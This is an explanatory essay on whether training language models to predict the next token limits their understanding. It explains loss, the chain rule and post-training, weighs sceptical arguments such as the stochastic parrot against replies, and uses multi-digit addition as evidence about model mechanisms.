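# Whether training a model to predict the next token limits what it can come to understand

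## How a language model is trained to predict text

A large language model is a neural network that takes in a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every piece of text that could come next. Developers train it on an enormous body of writing, much of it from the web, adjusting it so that its probabilities fit that writing better. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini were all first trained this way. Some people think a system that learns only to predict the next piece of text can pick up only surface patterns, however well it predicts. Others reply that the task doesn't specify what the system learns in order to perform it, and that good prediction may require modelling whatever produced the text. Both sides appeal to details of the training task, often loosely, and a few of those details matter a good deal.

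### Tokens and their probabilities

A language model predicts tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A program cuts the text into tokens and replaces each with its index number in a fixed vocabulary. In English, most common words are single tokens. Words in other languages split into more pieces. For example, Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in the textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, count 27 tokens in the 12-word German title of Einstein's paper on mass and energy.

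Given the tokens so far (the context, or prefix), the model returns the conditional probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. In the textbook's simplified illustration, the model follows "So long and thanks for" with "all" at a probability of 0.44, "the" at 0.33, "your" at 0.15 and "that" at 0.08. To generate text, a program draws one token according to these probabilities, appends it to the context and runs the model again.

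The oldest way to estimate the probability of the next word is to count. In a small collection of questions to a Berkeley restaurant guide, the word "i" occurs 2,533 times and "want" follows it 827 times, so the estimated probability of "want" after "i" is 827/2,533, or 0.33. This is a bigram model, which predicts each word from the one before it. Counting fails for long contexts. Jurafsky and Martin point out that even the whole web is too small to give good counts of what follows "The water of Walden Pond is so beautifully", because people keep writing new sentences.

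A neural network computes the probability of each possible next token from the context, through a long series of arithmetic operations. Training sets the coefficients in these operations, which are called weights. Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion weights, and Meta trained it on more than 15 trillion tokens. The network uses the same weights for every context, so it returns probabilities even for contexts that never occurred in its training text. The debate is about whether those probabilities are any good, and what inside the network makes them good.

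### Loss and perplexity

Training needs a measure of how bad a prediction was. For language models the measure is cross-entropy loss, which in its general form compares the model's distribution q with the correct distribution p over the whole vocabulary:

loss = −Σ p(w) log q(w)

In a real text, exactly one token comes next, so the correct distribution gives that token probability 1 and every other token probability 0. All but one of the terms in the loss are then zero, and the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual next token. The loss is zero when that probability is 1 and grows without limit as it falls towards zero.

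Suppose a passage has three tokens, and the model gives the correct ones probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.9.

| Probability of the correct token | Loss (natural logarithm) | Loss in bits (base 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.693 | 1.000 |
| 0.25 | 1.386 | 2.000 |
| 0.9 | 0.105 | 0.152 |
| Mean | 0.728 | 1.051 |

The exponential of the mean loss is called the perplexity, and here it is e^0.728, or about 2.07. The model's average uncertainty was therefore roughly that of a blind choice between two equally likely tokens. The middle token accounts for nearly two thirds of the total loss. Loss is often concentrated this way, with a few hard tokens contributing more than many easy ones.

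The base of the logarithm affects only the unit of the loss. *Compression and Intelligence* (Greene, 2026) uses base 2 and describes the loss as average surprisal, the minimum number of bits per token needed to encode the text for someone who has the same model. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) tracks "log-perplexity", which is another name for the mean loss.

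Any comparison of models must use test text that was not in the training data, since a model can score well on text it has already seen without predicting anything new. The models should also split text into tokens in the same way, because perplexity is an average per token and Jurafsky and Martin warn that it is very sensitive to the choice of tokenizer. Greene avoids this problem by dividing the total number of bits by the length of the raw text in bytes.

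### One training step

In 1951 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, described a game in which a player guesses a hidden text letter by letter and hears the right answer after each mistake. In his example, the player guessed "THE" without help but had to be told the first three letters of "ROOM" before guessing the last. Jurafsky and Martin liken the training of a language model to this game, except that the training program changes the player after each round of guesses.

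The weights start at random values. A step then goes as follows. The program feeds in a batch of text, and the network puts out a distribution over next tokens at every position. The program computes the loss at each position and takes the mean. An algorithm named backpropagation works out, for every weight, how much the mean loss would change if that weight rose slightly; the full list of these slopes is the gradient. Gradient descent then moves each weight a little way downhill:

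new weight = old weight − learning rate × slope

where the learning rate is a small number that sets the size of the step. The program fetches another batch and repeats.

The effect is easiest to follow at the network's output. The last layer gives each token a raw score, and a function named softmax turns the scores into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing by their sum. In the textbook's illustration, scores of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5 give probabilities of 0.44 for "all", 0.33 for "the", 0.15 for "your" and 0.08 for "that". If "all" was the true next token, the loss is 0.81. The slope of the loss for each score is the token's probability, minus 1 if the token was the right one. The slope is therefore −0.56 for "all" and equal to the probability for each of the others. Subtracting each slope from its score raises the score for "all" and lowers the others in proportion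 to their probabilities. One full subtraction would raise the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.64 and cut the loss to 0.45. Real training can change the scores only by adjusting the weights that produce them. It does this in much smaller steps and for many tokens at once, so a change that helps in one context also shifts the predictions in others.

The correction depends only on the network's output probabilities and the token that came next. The procedure doesn't specify what the network's internal states should represent.

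During training, the network predicts each token from the real text before it, even where its own earlier predictions were wrong. Researchers call this teacher forcing. During generation, the network predicts each token from its own earlier output instead. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) argue in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* that debates about next-token prediction often conflate the two procedures, although a fault in one may not be a fault in the other.

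### From single tokens to whole texts

It is tempting to think that a system that predicts one token at a time must lose sight of anything longer than a token. As a claim about probabilities, this is false. By the definition of conditional probability, the chance that two things both happen is the chance of one times the chance of the other given the one. Applying this repeatedly to a text of n tokens gives the chain rule:

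P(w₁, w₂, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

The left-hand side is the probability of the whole text, and the right-hand side contains only next-token probabilities. The rule is exact and requires no assumptions about language. *How Generative Models Generate* (2026) notes that it holds for any joint distribution.

Next-token probabilities can be calculated from the probabilities of whole texts, and vice versa. For example, a source might print only two-word texts, with "red wine" appearing 50% of the time, "red paint" 20% and "white paint" 30%. The first word is then "red" with probability 0.7, and the word after "red" is "wine" with probability 0.5/0.7, or about 0.71. Multiplying 0.7 by 0.5/0.7 gives back the 0.5 for "red wine", and the same method works for the other two texts. The 0.7 for "red" is the sum of the probabilities of all texts that begin with "red", so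 the correct probability of an early token depends on how whole texts go on.

Logarithms turn products into sums, so the total loss over a passage equals minus the logarithm of the passage's probability. In the three-token example, 0.5 × 0.25 × 0.9 is 0.1125, and minus its natural logarithm is 2.185, the sum of the three losses. Lowering the mean loss per token is therefore equivalent to raising the probability of the whole training text.

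A bigram model throws information away because it shortens the prefix to a single word. It estimates the probability of "i want english food" by multiplying the probabilities of each word given only the word before it, so "food" depends on "english" and on nothing earlier. Modern models condition on tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens and need not discard anything within that span, though they still lose the beginning of a text longer than their context.

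The chain rule is a limited defence of next-token prediction. It shows that for any distribution over texts, some next-token predictor matches it exactly. Bachmann and Nagarajan accept this, given enough context, memory and computation, but observe that it concerns only what a predictor can express. It doesn't show that training will find that predictor, or which distribution is worth matching. *Large Language Models* (2026) takes the target to be the distribution defined by all the text now available on Earth. A perfect predictor of that distribution would reproduce people's mistakes as often as people make them.

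### Base models and post-training

Training a model in this way on a large, general body of text is called pretraining, and it produces a base model. A base model continues text rather than answering it. When researchers told an early GPT model to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, it produced a similar request: "Explain the theory of gravity to a 6 year old." This is a reasonable prediction, since requests often come in lists.

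Developers therefore train the model further. Jurafsky and Martin describe three stages of this post-training. Instruction tuning trains the model on instructions paired with suitable responses, with the same cross-entropy loss applied only to the response tokens. Preference alignment uses pairs of responses to the same prompt and makes the one that people (or another model) preferred more probable than the one they rejected. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards has the model attempt problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics exercises, and makes the attempts that reach correct answers more probable. In this last stage the model learns from its own attempts instead of human text, and is scored on whether its answers are correct instead of on the probability it assigns to that text.

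The systems that people use in 2026 have had both pretraining and post-training, so "It was only trained to predict the next token" is true of a base model but not of a chatbot. A chatbot still outputs a distribution over next tokens, and so does an agent, whose calls to a search engine or a calculator are also tokens. "Next-token predictor" can refer to how a system was trained or to the form of its output, and it is easy to switch between these meanings in the middle of an argument.

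How much each phase of training contributes is disputed. *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (2026), in the magazine The Argument, credits post-training with almost all of the intelligent behaviour that users observe. Its demonstration used GPT-2, a small base model from 2019, which answered a question about who was president in 1880 with invented biography. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, takes nearly the opposite view, that the other methods mostly harness intelligence that came from training a predictor on a very large body of data. The GPT-2 demonstration does not settle much because the model is a very weak predictor, as the article partly concedes. A base model may also have learned an answer that the prompt's wording fails to draw out. Jurafsky and Martin point out that if the prompt is a question followed by "A:", a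 good language model should give the answer high probability, because so much of its training text has that form. This favours Pachocki's view for factual knowledge, but not necessarily for long chains of reasoning, where reinforcement learning may add more.

### Three senses of "understand"

The Argument published a reply to Tyler Austin Harper, who had written in The Atlantic that language models "do not, cannot, and will not 'understand' anything at all". The reply listed things that Claude had done, including finding and fixing the bug that crashed a video game. That example is a fairly good answer to Harper if he meant that the model cannot work out what a piece of code does, but it doesn't answer him if he meant that no experience accompanies the model's output. Three senses of "understand" need to be separated.

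In the sense of understanding as representation, a model understands a text if it has internal states that carry information about what the text describes and uses those states to produce its output. For example, if someone in a story moves a box from the kitchen to the garage, the model would need a state that differs according to where the box is, and that state would have to affect which tokens the model makes probable.

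Understanding as use in new tasks also requires the model to apply what it represents to tasks it did not meet in training. In the box example, it might answer a question about where to look, or notice that a later sentence contradicts the move. A model can do this to varying degrees, and the ability is hard to test because a training set of trillions of tokens may already contain the supposedly new task.

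Understanding as *grasp of meaning* requires more than having and using information. It may require reference (a connection between the word "box" and actual boxes), an intention to say something by using the word, or experience of the things in question, and people disagree about which. Jurafsky and Martin describe the distributional hypothesis, a theory from the 1950s that a learner can get some aspects of meaning from text alone. For example, "difficult" appears near the same words as "hard", so the two probably mean similar things. A sceptic could accept this and still reply that a learner can know which words go together without knowing what difficulty is.

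Experiments can directly test only whether a model represents something and whether it can use that representation in new tasks. A researcher can read an internal state, alter it and check whether the output changes accordingly, or can set a task known to be absent from the training text. Neither result by itself shows that the model refers to boxes or means anything by the word "box". People can accept every measurement and still disagree about what meaning requires. Someone with a definite theory of reference could use such findings to argue for or against a model's grasp of meaning, but the conclusion would be only as secure as the theory.

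## The case that the training objective sets a limit

Pretraining adjusts a model based only on the probability it gave to the actual next token. Some linguists and philosophers conclude that this process cannot produce understanding.

1. Pretraining rewards a model for matching text and for nothing else.
2. A system can match text without understanding it.
3. Therefore nothing in pretraining produces understanding.
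4. Pretraining would lead to fluent text whether or not the model understood anything, so fluent text is no evidence that it does.

The first step is correct for pretraining, though not for the reinforcement learning that often follows. The third step doesn't follow from the first two. A child can get full marks on a multiplication test by memorising the table, but some children who practise for the test learn to multiply. It follows only that the objective doesn't guarantee understanding. To show that the objective sets a limit, a critic also has to argue that understanding would not help a model to match text, or that training will always produce a simpler method first.

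The fourth step depends on how well a system could do without understanding. Suppose a system that understands would solve a certain kind of new problem 90% of the time, and a system that doesn't would solve it 10% of the time. A correct solution then multiplies the odds that the system understands by nine. If both would manage small talk 95% of the time, good small talk doesn't change the odds. Fluency may therefore be very weak evidence of understanding, even though success at harder tasks is strong evidence.

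### Learning from form alone

Bender and Koller (2020) give the best-known version of the argument in *Climbing towards NLU*. They use "form" for anything observable in language, such as marks on a page or sounds. They define meaning as a relation between form and something outside language, primarily the speaker's communicative intent, which is what the speaker wants to get across. They write this relation as M ⊆ E × I, a set of pairs of expressions (E) and intents (I). To understand an expression is to recover the intent paired with it. Someone who says "Open the window!" has a window in mind, but a body of text contains only the expression. Bender and Koller conclude that a learner can't work out the pairs from text alone, however much text it has.

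Bender and Koller illustrate this with a story. Two people, A and B, live alone on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen anything on the islands, but it becomes good at predicting B's replies, and eventually it cuts the cable and answers in B's place. It can handle small talk. When A describes a coconut catapult she has invented, the octopus can only reply as B did to similar messages, with "Cool idea, great job!" Then a bear chases A, who has only some sticks and asks how to make a weapon, and the octopus has no useful answer. When Bender and Koller gave GPT-2 the bear question, it generated "You're not going to get away with this!"

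The story conflicts with step 2. Bender and Koller think that a system trained only on form will fail a sensitive enough test, so it can't keep matching text forever. The philosopher John Searle assumed the opposite in 1980. In his Chinese room, a person who knows no Chinese follows rules for manipulating Chinese symbols so well that outsiders think the replies come from a Chinese speaker. Searle held that there would still be no understanding in the room, so his argument, unlike Bender and Koller's, doesn't predict that models will fail at anything.

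The prediction looks wrong, since chatbots in 2026 give sensible advice about sticks and bears. This doesn't quite refute Bender and Koller, because they define a language model as a system trained only to predict strings, and chatbots have had other training, often including images. But they also discuss models that fit their definition and learn to translate from separate texts in two languages. They write that if such models became as accurate as ordinary translation systems, this would seem to contradict their conclusion. They then suggest that it might show instead that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. Once a defender can say this about any task, the argument no longer gives us any predictions to test and becomes a claim about the definition of "understand", like Searle's.

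Bender and Koller concede more in a second thought experiment, in which a model is trained on all the Java code on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work, and then asked to run a program. They consider this plainly unfair, because code doesn't show what happens when it runs. Colleagues pointed out that GitHub is full of unit tests, which state what output a program should give for a certain input. Bender and Koller accepted that a learner could conceivably get meaning from these, but only if its developers had equipped it to recognise them. That condition seems unnecessary, because the expected output is text like any other, and the training loss already measures how well the model predicts it. If unit tests go beyond pure form, so does a good deal of ordinary training text, including every exercise printed with its answer.

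Bender and Koller also cite studies of how children learn language. Dutch-speaking children who chose to watch German television did not learn German from it, and babies learn new speech sounds from a person in the room but not from a recording. Television pairs words with pictures, so if these findings apply to machines at all, they suggest that a learner needs to interact with people, not just to have a link between words and things.

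### The stochastic parrot

Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021), in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, applied the argument to the text that models generate. They describe a language model as a system "for haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, according to how likely they are to combine and without reference to meaning. They call this a stochastic parrot ("stochastic" means governed by chance). They argue that its apparent coherence comes from readers, who are used to inferring what a writer believes and intends and do so automatically even when there is no writer.

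This is a good reason to distrust the feeling that a chatbot understands. But it can't show that nothing lies behind the text, because readers interpret text written by people in the same way. To reach that conclusion, Bender, Gebru and colleagues also need their claim that a model's text isn't based on an intent, a model of the world or a model of the reader's mind, and couldn't be, because the training data "never included sharing thoughts with a listener". However, a learner may come to model something its data never included directly, and the two sides disagree about whether language models do.

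### Keeping the objective in view

Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, suggests that people remind themselves what a model does before saying that it knows or believes something. Someone who gives a model the words "The first person to walk on the Moon was" is, in an important sense, asking which words are likely to come next in human writing. "Neil Armstrong" is a good answer, just as "little star" is a good answer after "Twinkle twinkle". Knowing that "Burundi" is likely to follow "The country to the south of Rwanda is" differs from knowing that Burundi is south of Rwanda.

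The two kinds of knowledge differ, but a model with the first might also have the second. Shanahan considers whether a network, in learning to predict, might have discovered internal mechanisms that deserve to be called knowledge or belief. He answers that the model by itself cannot check its words against any reality. This objection concerns what the model is connected to and has little to do with the training objective. Shanahan also imagines a model trained from scratch by human raters, who start with random tokens and favour whatever looks meaningful. With an astronomical number of raters, it would end up with abilities like those of an ordinary model. He concludes that the finished model matters more than how it was trained.

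In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, Shanahan (2024) denied having argued that a chatbot can't have beliefs because it is just a next-token predictor, as many readers had thought. His point was about when the word "belief" is appropriate. People use it of creatures that find things out and change what they do, and a simple chatbot can't go and look whether a pot is full of water. He wrote that the word needs less caution as systems gain images, web access, the ability to run code, or a body. By this standard, an agent that runs a program, reads the error message and corrects its answer has a better claim to beliefs than the chatbots of 2022 had.

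### How strong a limit, and where it comes from

A person who says that the objective sets a limit could mean any of four things, and different evidence bears on each.

| Strength of the limit | Claim | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible | No amount of this training produces understanding | One clear case in which it did |
| Unlikely | Training could produce understanding but usually settles on something else | Understanding that turns up regularly in separately trained models |
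| Costly | Training produces understanding only with much more text or computation than another method would need | A comparison of methods at equal cost |
| Distorted | Training produces understanding with lasting faults | Faults that disappear as models improve |

Bender and Koller claim that it is impossible "in principle" for a system trained on form to learn meaning. The four-step argument supports only the much weaker claim that understanding isn't guaranteed, which is compatible with understanding being very likely. *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (2025) suggests that a model's understanding might be distorted, so that it knows gravity only through particular anecdotes and not as a universal law. Distortion is the easiest of the four claims to believe, since even a perfect predictor would copy human mistakes, however much it understood.

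The limit could come from the objective, from text being the only data, or from the design of the network and the system around it. We can tell which of these an argument relies on by asking what change would remove the limit. Bender and Koller's argument relies on the data. They allow that a model could learn some meaning from text paired with photographs, but they don't think replacing next-token prediction with another text task would help. Their main example, BERT, was trained to fill in missing words. People often cite them to show that next-token prediction can't lead to understanding, but their argument would apply equally to any other way of learning from text alone. Bender, Gebru and colleagues also rely mainly on the data, and they claim in addition that the machine can't share thoughts. Shanahan relies on the design of the whole system.

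Many systems now in use are trained on more than text, so a limit that comes from text alone does not apply to them. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, call the objection from text-only training fragile because the same kind of network can process images as well as words. They also question whether the objection holds for text. Cats cause people to write about cats, and that writing shapes the model, so a causal chain runs from cats to the model's internal states. Shanahan is more cautious about images. A model that labels a picture "dog" may be responding to a kennel that often appears beside dogs. That is a fair worry about any particular model, but researchers can test it by removing the kennel from the picture.

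Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, come closest to arguing from the training objective itself. They hold that a speaker's intentions settle what words mean on a given occasion. "A bat is stuck in the window" may be about an animal or a piece of sports equipment, depending on which the speaker had in mind. They argue that models can't have such intentions, partly because "from start to finish, LLMs are trained to predict tokens". In their view, any beliefs a model had would be about correlations between tokens, and any intention would be to predict a token.

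The phrase "from start to finish" is no longer accurate, because reinforcement learning can reward a correct answer that appears in no text. The bigger problem is the assumption that a learner can have beliefs only about what it is scored on, since a student who cares only about marks can still learn chemistry. Hattiangadi and Schoubye also argue from the model's design that the program which splits up text gives "bat" the same number whichever kind of bat is meant, but this is true only of the input. As Goldstein and Levinstein explain, each layer of the network updates its internal state for a word using the words before it, so "bat" can lead to different states after "cricket" and after "cave". These objections don't address the premise that meaning requires intentions. But that premise concerns the grasp of meaning, and a model could lack that grasp while still representing bats and using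 those representations in new tasks.

Other recent statements of the sceptical view are often milder. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) attributes models' outputs mainly to pattern processing rather than comprehension "in the human sense", but allows that some systems may have a form of understanding. In *Contra Literacy-Laundering*, Ray and Guest (2026) still defend describing models as stochastic parrots, but their main concern is what people lose when a machine's pattern-matching replaces their own thinking, a loss that would be just as real if the machine understood everything. Neither side can appeal to a consensus, and the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the field as "deeply divided".

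### Arguments from a model's causal history

Most of these arguments move from how a model's behaviour came about to the conclusion that a mind is unnecessary to explain it, or ruled out. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, sort such arguments by their form and by what they appeal to. One form, the superfluity argument, is that the causal history already explains the behaviour, so understanding adds nothing to the explanation. The other, the exclusion argument, is that the history lacks something understanding requires, so understanding can't be the explanation. Either form can appeal to how the model was trained or to the mechanism that produces its output.

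| | Superfluity | Exclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Training | A model reports conscious experiences because its training text contains many such reports | A model that learned by predicting words, and not by talking with people, cannot understand language |
| Mechanism | An apparent belief is only a successful next-token prediction | A model's outputs come from multiplying matrices, which involves no body, and pain requires a body |

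A superfluity argument works only if the two explanations compete, so that accepting one means rejecting the other, and the debunking explanation is the better one. Grzankowski and colleagues think that most such arguments fail because the explanations don't compete. People accept that the same human action can be explained both by neurons and by beliefs. A critic who says that a model has no beliefs because it is only predicting tokens must either apply the same reasoning to people or explain why the two explanations compete for models but not for people.

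Explaining a model's behavior by its training often doesn't rule out other explanations either. "Next-token prediction on broad data" covers many different tasks. Continuing "2 + 2 =" is an arithmetic task, and continuing "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" is a logical one. A model could therefore have learned to reason *because* it was trained to predict tokens. Shanahan uses almost the same sentence about Socrates to argue the opposite, that we are only asking the model which words are likely to come next. Both descriptions of the task are true. The sentence is a poor test of reasoning, though, because a model could also finish it from memory.

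Shanahan gives an example of reasoning with invented words: if all squirgles are splonky and Gilfred is a squirgle, then Gilfred is splonky. A model that gets many such cases right, with new invented words each time, must be using the form of the argument in some way. It doesn't need to know what a squirgle is, so Shanahan accepts that a model's lack of contact with the world is no objection here. He still questions whether a model's steps follow logic reliably, and we can't tell that from the training objective.

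Grzankowski and colleagues concede that training on text full of people's reports of their experiences plausibly gives a complete explanation of why a model produces similar reports, and that this explanation does compete with the idea that the model is conscious. Reasoning seems to differ from experience because reaching valid conclusions to new arguments is a large part of what we mean by reasoning, whereas a system could produce every sentence about pain correctly and feel nothing. A superfluity argument is therefore strongest against claims about experience, and much weaker against claims about representation or use in new tasks.

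The second condition is that the debunking explanation be better than one that appeals to mental states. Grzankowski and colleagues argue that it is less informative. Its main attraction is simplicity, but simplicity decides between explanations only when they are otherwise equal. In a Sally-Anne test, Sally puts a ball in a basket and leaves, Anne moves the ball to a box, and the model is asked where Sally will look. The fact that the model was trained to predict the next token is equally compatible with "basket" and "box", so it gives no reason to expect either answer in the next story. If the model can work out what the characters believe, we should expect it to succeed on other stories of this kind, which researchers can test.

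A sceptic might object that the debunking explanation also lets us predict that the model will fail when the story changes slightly. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that this prediction comes from a different hypothesis, that the model relies on superficial patterns. Next-token training is compatible with both that hypothesis and a real ability to reason about beliefs. This reply seems right, but it means both sides have to accept the test results. If a model's scores fall sharply on small variations, superficial patterns become the better explanation, even though the training objective didn't rule out real reasoning.

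Anyone making an exclusion argument has to show that some condition is necessary for understanding and that models don't meet it. Bender, Gebru and colleagues assert that language models don't model the reader's mind. A network might learn to do so by predicting what people write, or in post-training that scores its answers by people's preferences, so the assertion needs evidence. Exclusion arguments about pain treat having a body as the necessary condition, but researchers dispute whether conscious experience requires one. Grzankowski and colleagues call the prospects for exclusion arguments "bleak". That may be too harsh for arguments about meaning, since there can be independent reasons to think that meaning depends on a speaker's intentions, though someone making that argument would still have to show that a model has no intentions.

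### "It was never trained to represent the world"

Goldstein and Levinstein answer a closely related objection, that models don't represent the world because nobody trained them to. Teleosemantics, a family of theories in philosophy, gives the objection some support. On these theories, an internal state represents something only if the system acquired the state because it did a certain job, such as tracking that thing. Pretraining keeps whatever helps to predict words, so a sceptic can say that models didn't acquire their internal states because those states tracked the world.

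One of Goldstein and Levinstein's four replies to the objection is that people also learn a great deal by picking up patterns, and we don't deny that people understand. This reply defeats the claim that learning from patterns rules out understanding, but few sceptics need a claim that strong.

Another argument against a limit is that models acquire abilities that were not part of the objective, such as learning a new task from a few examples in the prompt. Shanahan argues that this ability is much closer to the objective than it looks. Human writing contains many series of items that share a pattern, so a good predictor that has seen "brink, brank -> brunk" and "spliffy, splaffy -> spluffy" will continue "crick, crack ->" with "cruck". But the example also helps Goldstein and Levinstein, because a model could not simply recall "cruck" as the usual continuation, and the objective rewarded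 finding a general pattern.

The most important reply is that a model may represent the world as a means of predicting words. Some internal grasp of physics, for example, would help it predict the text of a physics textbook. Training could then retain an internal state because it helps with prediction, and the state could help because it tracks something in the world, which would meet the teleosemantic condition. People often make the same point with evolution, which selected for reproduction and produced eyes. Goldstein and Levinstein grant that pretraining puts no direct pressure on a model to represent the world or the truth, so this reply shows only that indirect pressure could be enough. To show that it has been enough, they point in their fourth reply to structured internal states that researchers have found inside trained models, including some that track the board in the game Othello.

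## Whether "statistical" describes a mechanism

Sceptics often sum up their case by saying that a language model is only "statistical". *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, for instance, holds that models "mainly work through statistical inference over language data". The word can apply to four things about a model, and people who use it rarely say which they mean.

| What is statistical | What this means | Is it true of language models? |
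|---|---|---|
| The objective | Training lowers an average loss over a large sample of text | Yes, all of them |
| The data | The text contains words and sequences that occur with certain frequencies | Yes, all of them |
| The output | The model gives a probability to every possible next token | Yes, all of them |
| The mechanism | The model gets its probabilities by consulting stored frequencies of words that occur together | This needs testing |

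Suppose two models are trained on the same data and give the same probabilities for every text, so their loss is also the same. One stores a table of word sequences with the frequency of each continuation. The other keeps track of what the text describes, such as which room a box is in. A model with a statistical objective, statistical data and statistical output could therefore use either mechanism.

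Most philosophers think it matters how a machine produces its replies. In 1981 Ned Block imagined a machine, now known as Blockhead, whose programmers had stored a sensible reply to every question a judge might ask. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) reports a consensus that Blockhead would not be intelligent, however well it conversed. If language models also work by looking up stored replies, the sceptic has a strong case.

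Learning from statistical data doesn't imply that a model works by look-up, though many arguments assume it does. Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, call this reasoning the String Statistics Strawman. It starts from Noam Chomsky's observation in 1957 that "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" is grammatical, although a simple model based on word counts can't distinguish an ungrammatical sentence from a merely rare one. The conclusion drawn is that language models can't have learned grammar, because they also learn from strings of words. But people learn to speak from sounds, and nobody concludes that they can represent only sounds. A model can also have a grammar and still produce statistical output. For example, a probabilistic context-free grammar builds sentences out of nested phrases by explicit rules and gives each sentence a probability.

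### Marr's three levels

David Marr, who studied vision, distinguished three levels at which we can describe anything that processes information. The task level (Marr called it "computational") covers what the system works out and from what information. The algorithm level covers the steps it takes and the representations it uses. The implementation level covers the physical parts that carry out the steps.

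Suppose the task is to add two numbers. One algorithm adds column by column and carries, and another counts up from the larger number. Either could run on very different hardware. Klatzmann and Doerig (2026) point out in *What biology can, and cannot, tell us about conscious AI* that addition relies on biology in a brain but not in a calculator.

The statistical objective, data and output all belong at the task level. The objective and data describe how a model came about, but they also determine which task training prepared it for. Look-up belongs at the algorithm level, and "it only multiplies matrices" belongs at or near the implementation level. Many algorithms can perform the same task, so we can't infer which one a model uses from a description of the task.

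This also limits what people impressed by language models can conclude. Futrell and Mahowald argued that models can inform the study of human language. Some of their critics replied, citing Marr's levels of analysis, that a model may match people's behaviour on a task and still process sentences by quite different steps.

### Redescription and "just an X"

Millière and Buckner find what they call the redescription fallacy throughout the debate. It is the mistake of arguing that a system can't have some cognitive capacity simply because what it does can be described in less abstract and less flattering terms, such as "statistical calculations" or "next-token predictions". The same reasoning would imply that a piano can't produce harmony because it is a collection of hammers striking strings, and that a brain can't think because it is a collection of firing neurons.

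The argument that a model can't understand because it is "statistical" needs a further premise, that nothing statistical could understand. Some descriptions of a model do rule out a capacity. A bigram model can't reliably choose between "is" and "are" after "The dogs that chased the cat", because it conditions only on "cat". "It predicts the next token" rules out much less. The chain rule guarantees that for any distribution over texts, including texts written by people who understand their subject, some next-token predictor matches it.

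In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) call the same move "just an X", and their examples include describing ChatGPT as "just autocomplete on steroids". Michael Jordan is a basketball player, but it doesn't follow that he is just a basketball player. A hundred-dollar bill is dyed linen and cotton, but it is still worth a hundred dollars. They think such remarks rely on the word "just" to persuade and give no argument for it.

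They also consider a better version of the argument, which adds the premise that the X features fully explain everything the system does. They first object that nobody has come close to explaining all of a language model's behaviour by text statistics alone, which seems right. They also object that a sceptic who counts understanding questions as part of "everything the system does" has conceded that the model understands, while one who excludes it has assumed the sceptical conclusion from the start.

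The dilemma overlooks a position open to the sceptic, who can describe the behaviour neutrally, as producing certain words after certain other words, and then claim that stored frequencies account for all of it. This doesn't assume in advance that the model lacks understanding. To conclude that it does, the sceptic would still have to show that an explanation in terms of frequencies competes with one in terms of understanding, but the claim is a serious hypothesis about how models work, and it makes predictions.

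### Adding two ten-digit numbers

Addition is a useful test because we can count the cases. There are 9 billion ten-digit numbers, which make about 8 × 10^19 ordered pairs. Even if every one of Llama 3.1's 15 trillion training tokens had been a complete sum, the text would have covered only about one pair in 5 million. So a system that correctly adds randomly chosen pairs can't be finding each sum in its training text and copying the answer.

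A language model outputs a probability distribution over the next token, whatever method it uses. For example, 4,738,291,056 + 2,915,640,387 = 7,653,931,443. To be correct, a model that writes the answer from left to right has to begin with 7, because 4 and 2 make 6 and the next column carries 1. When a ten-digit number beginning with 4 is added to one beginning with 2, the answer begins with 6 about half the time and with 7 the other half. A model that relied only on those frequencies would give each digit a probability of about 0.5, for a loss of 0.69 on the first digit. A model that worked out the carry might give 7 a probability of 0.99, for a loss of 0.01. The training objective favours the second model, though both are equally "statistical" in their output.

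Very small networks can do addition. Papailiopoulos runs a public challenge to build the smallest transformer (the kind of network behind most language models) that can add two numbers of up to ten digits. The rules require ordinary next-token generation, one digit at a time. The smallest trained network on the challenge's leaderboard has 62 weights and got all 10,000 random test sums right. People who set the weights by hand instead of training them have built networks that work with only 10.

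*MicroAdder* (Zarechnev, 2026) describes a network with 57 weights that got all 10,010 test sums right. At 32 bits per weight, it would have room to store only about 50 answers. In a typical run, a network in this project spent about the first 20,000 training steps learning to look up digits one by one, and got 50–70% of digits right but almost no complete sums. Then, within a few thousand steps, the share of complete sums it got right jumped from zero to over 90%. The network produced probabilities both before and after the jump, so someone who knew only that could not have told which method it was using.

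The training made addition easier for these networks to learn. It consisted only of sums, with the digits in reverse order, and Zarechnev included extra examples with long carries. The networks show that a next-token predictor can add without storing the answers, but they leave open whether training on ordinary text leads to anything similar.

Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026), in *AI-rithmetic*, tested large models released by 2025 on 100 random sums at each length from 1 to 100 digits. Accuracy fell as the numbers got longer, and most models already made a noticeable number of mistakes at 20 digits. In most mistakes, the model had either shifted one number sideways against the other or got a carry wrong in a borderline case, where a column added up to 9 or 10. These two kinds of mistake made up 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's errors, 62.9% of GPT-5's and 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. A system that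 retrieved whole sums would not be especially prone to carry errors. The errors look more like those of someone doing column addition carelessly, although the steps inside a large model may be quite different from the ones taught at school.

Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy did not drop this way when the model could run code, because it usually wrote a short Python program to do the sum. Claims about what a system can do should therefore specify its tools as well as its training objective, as *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) recommends.

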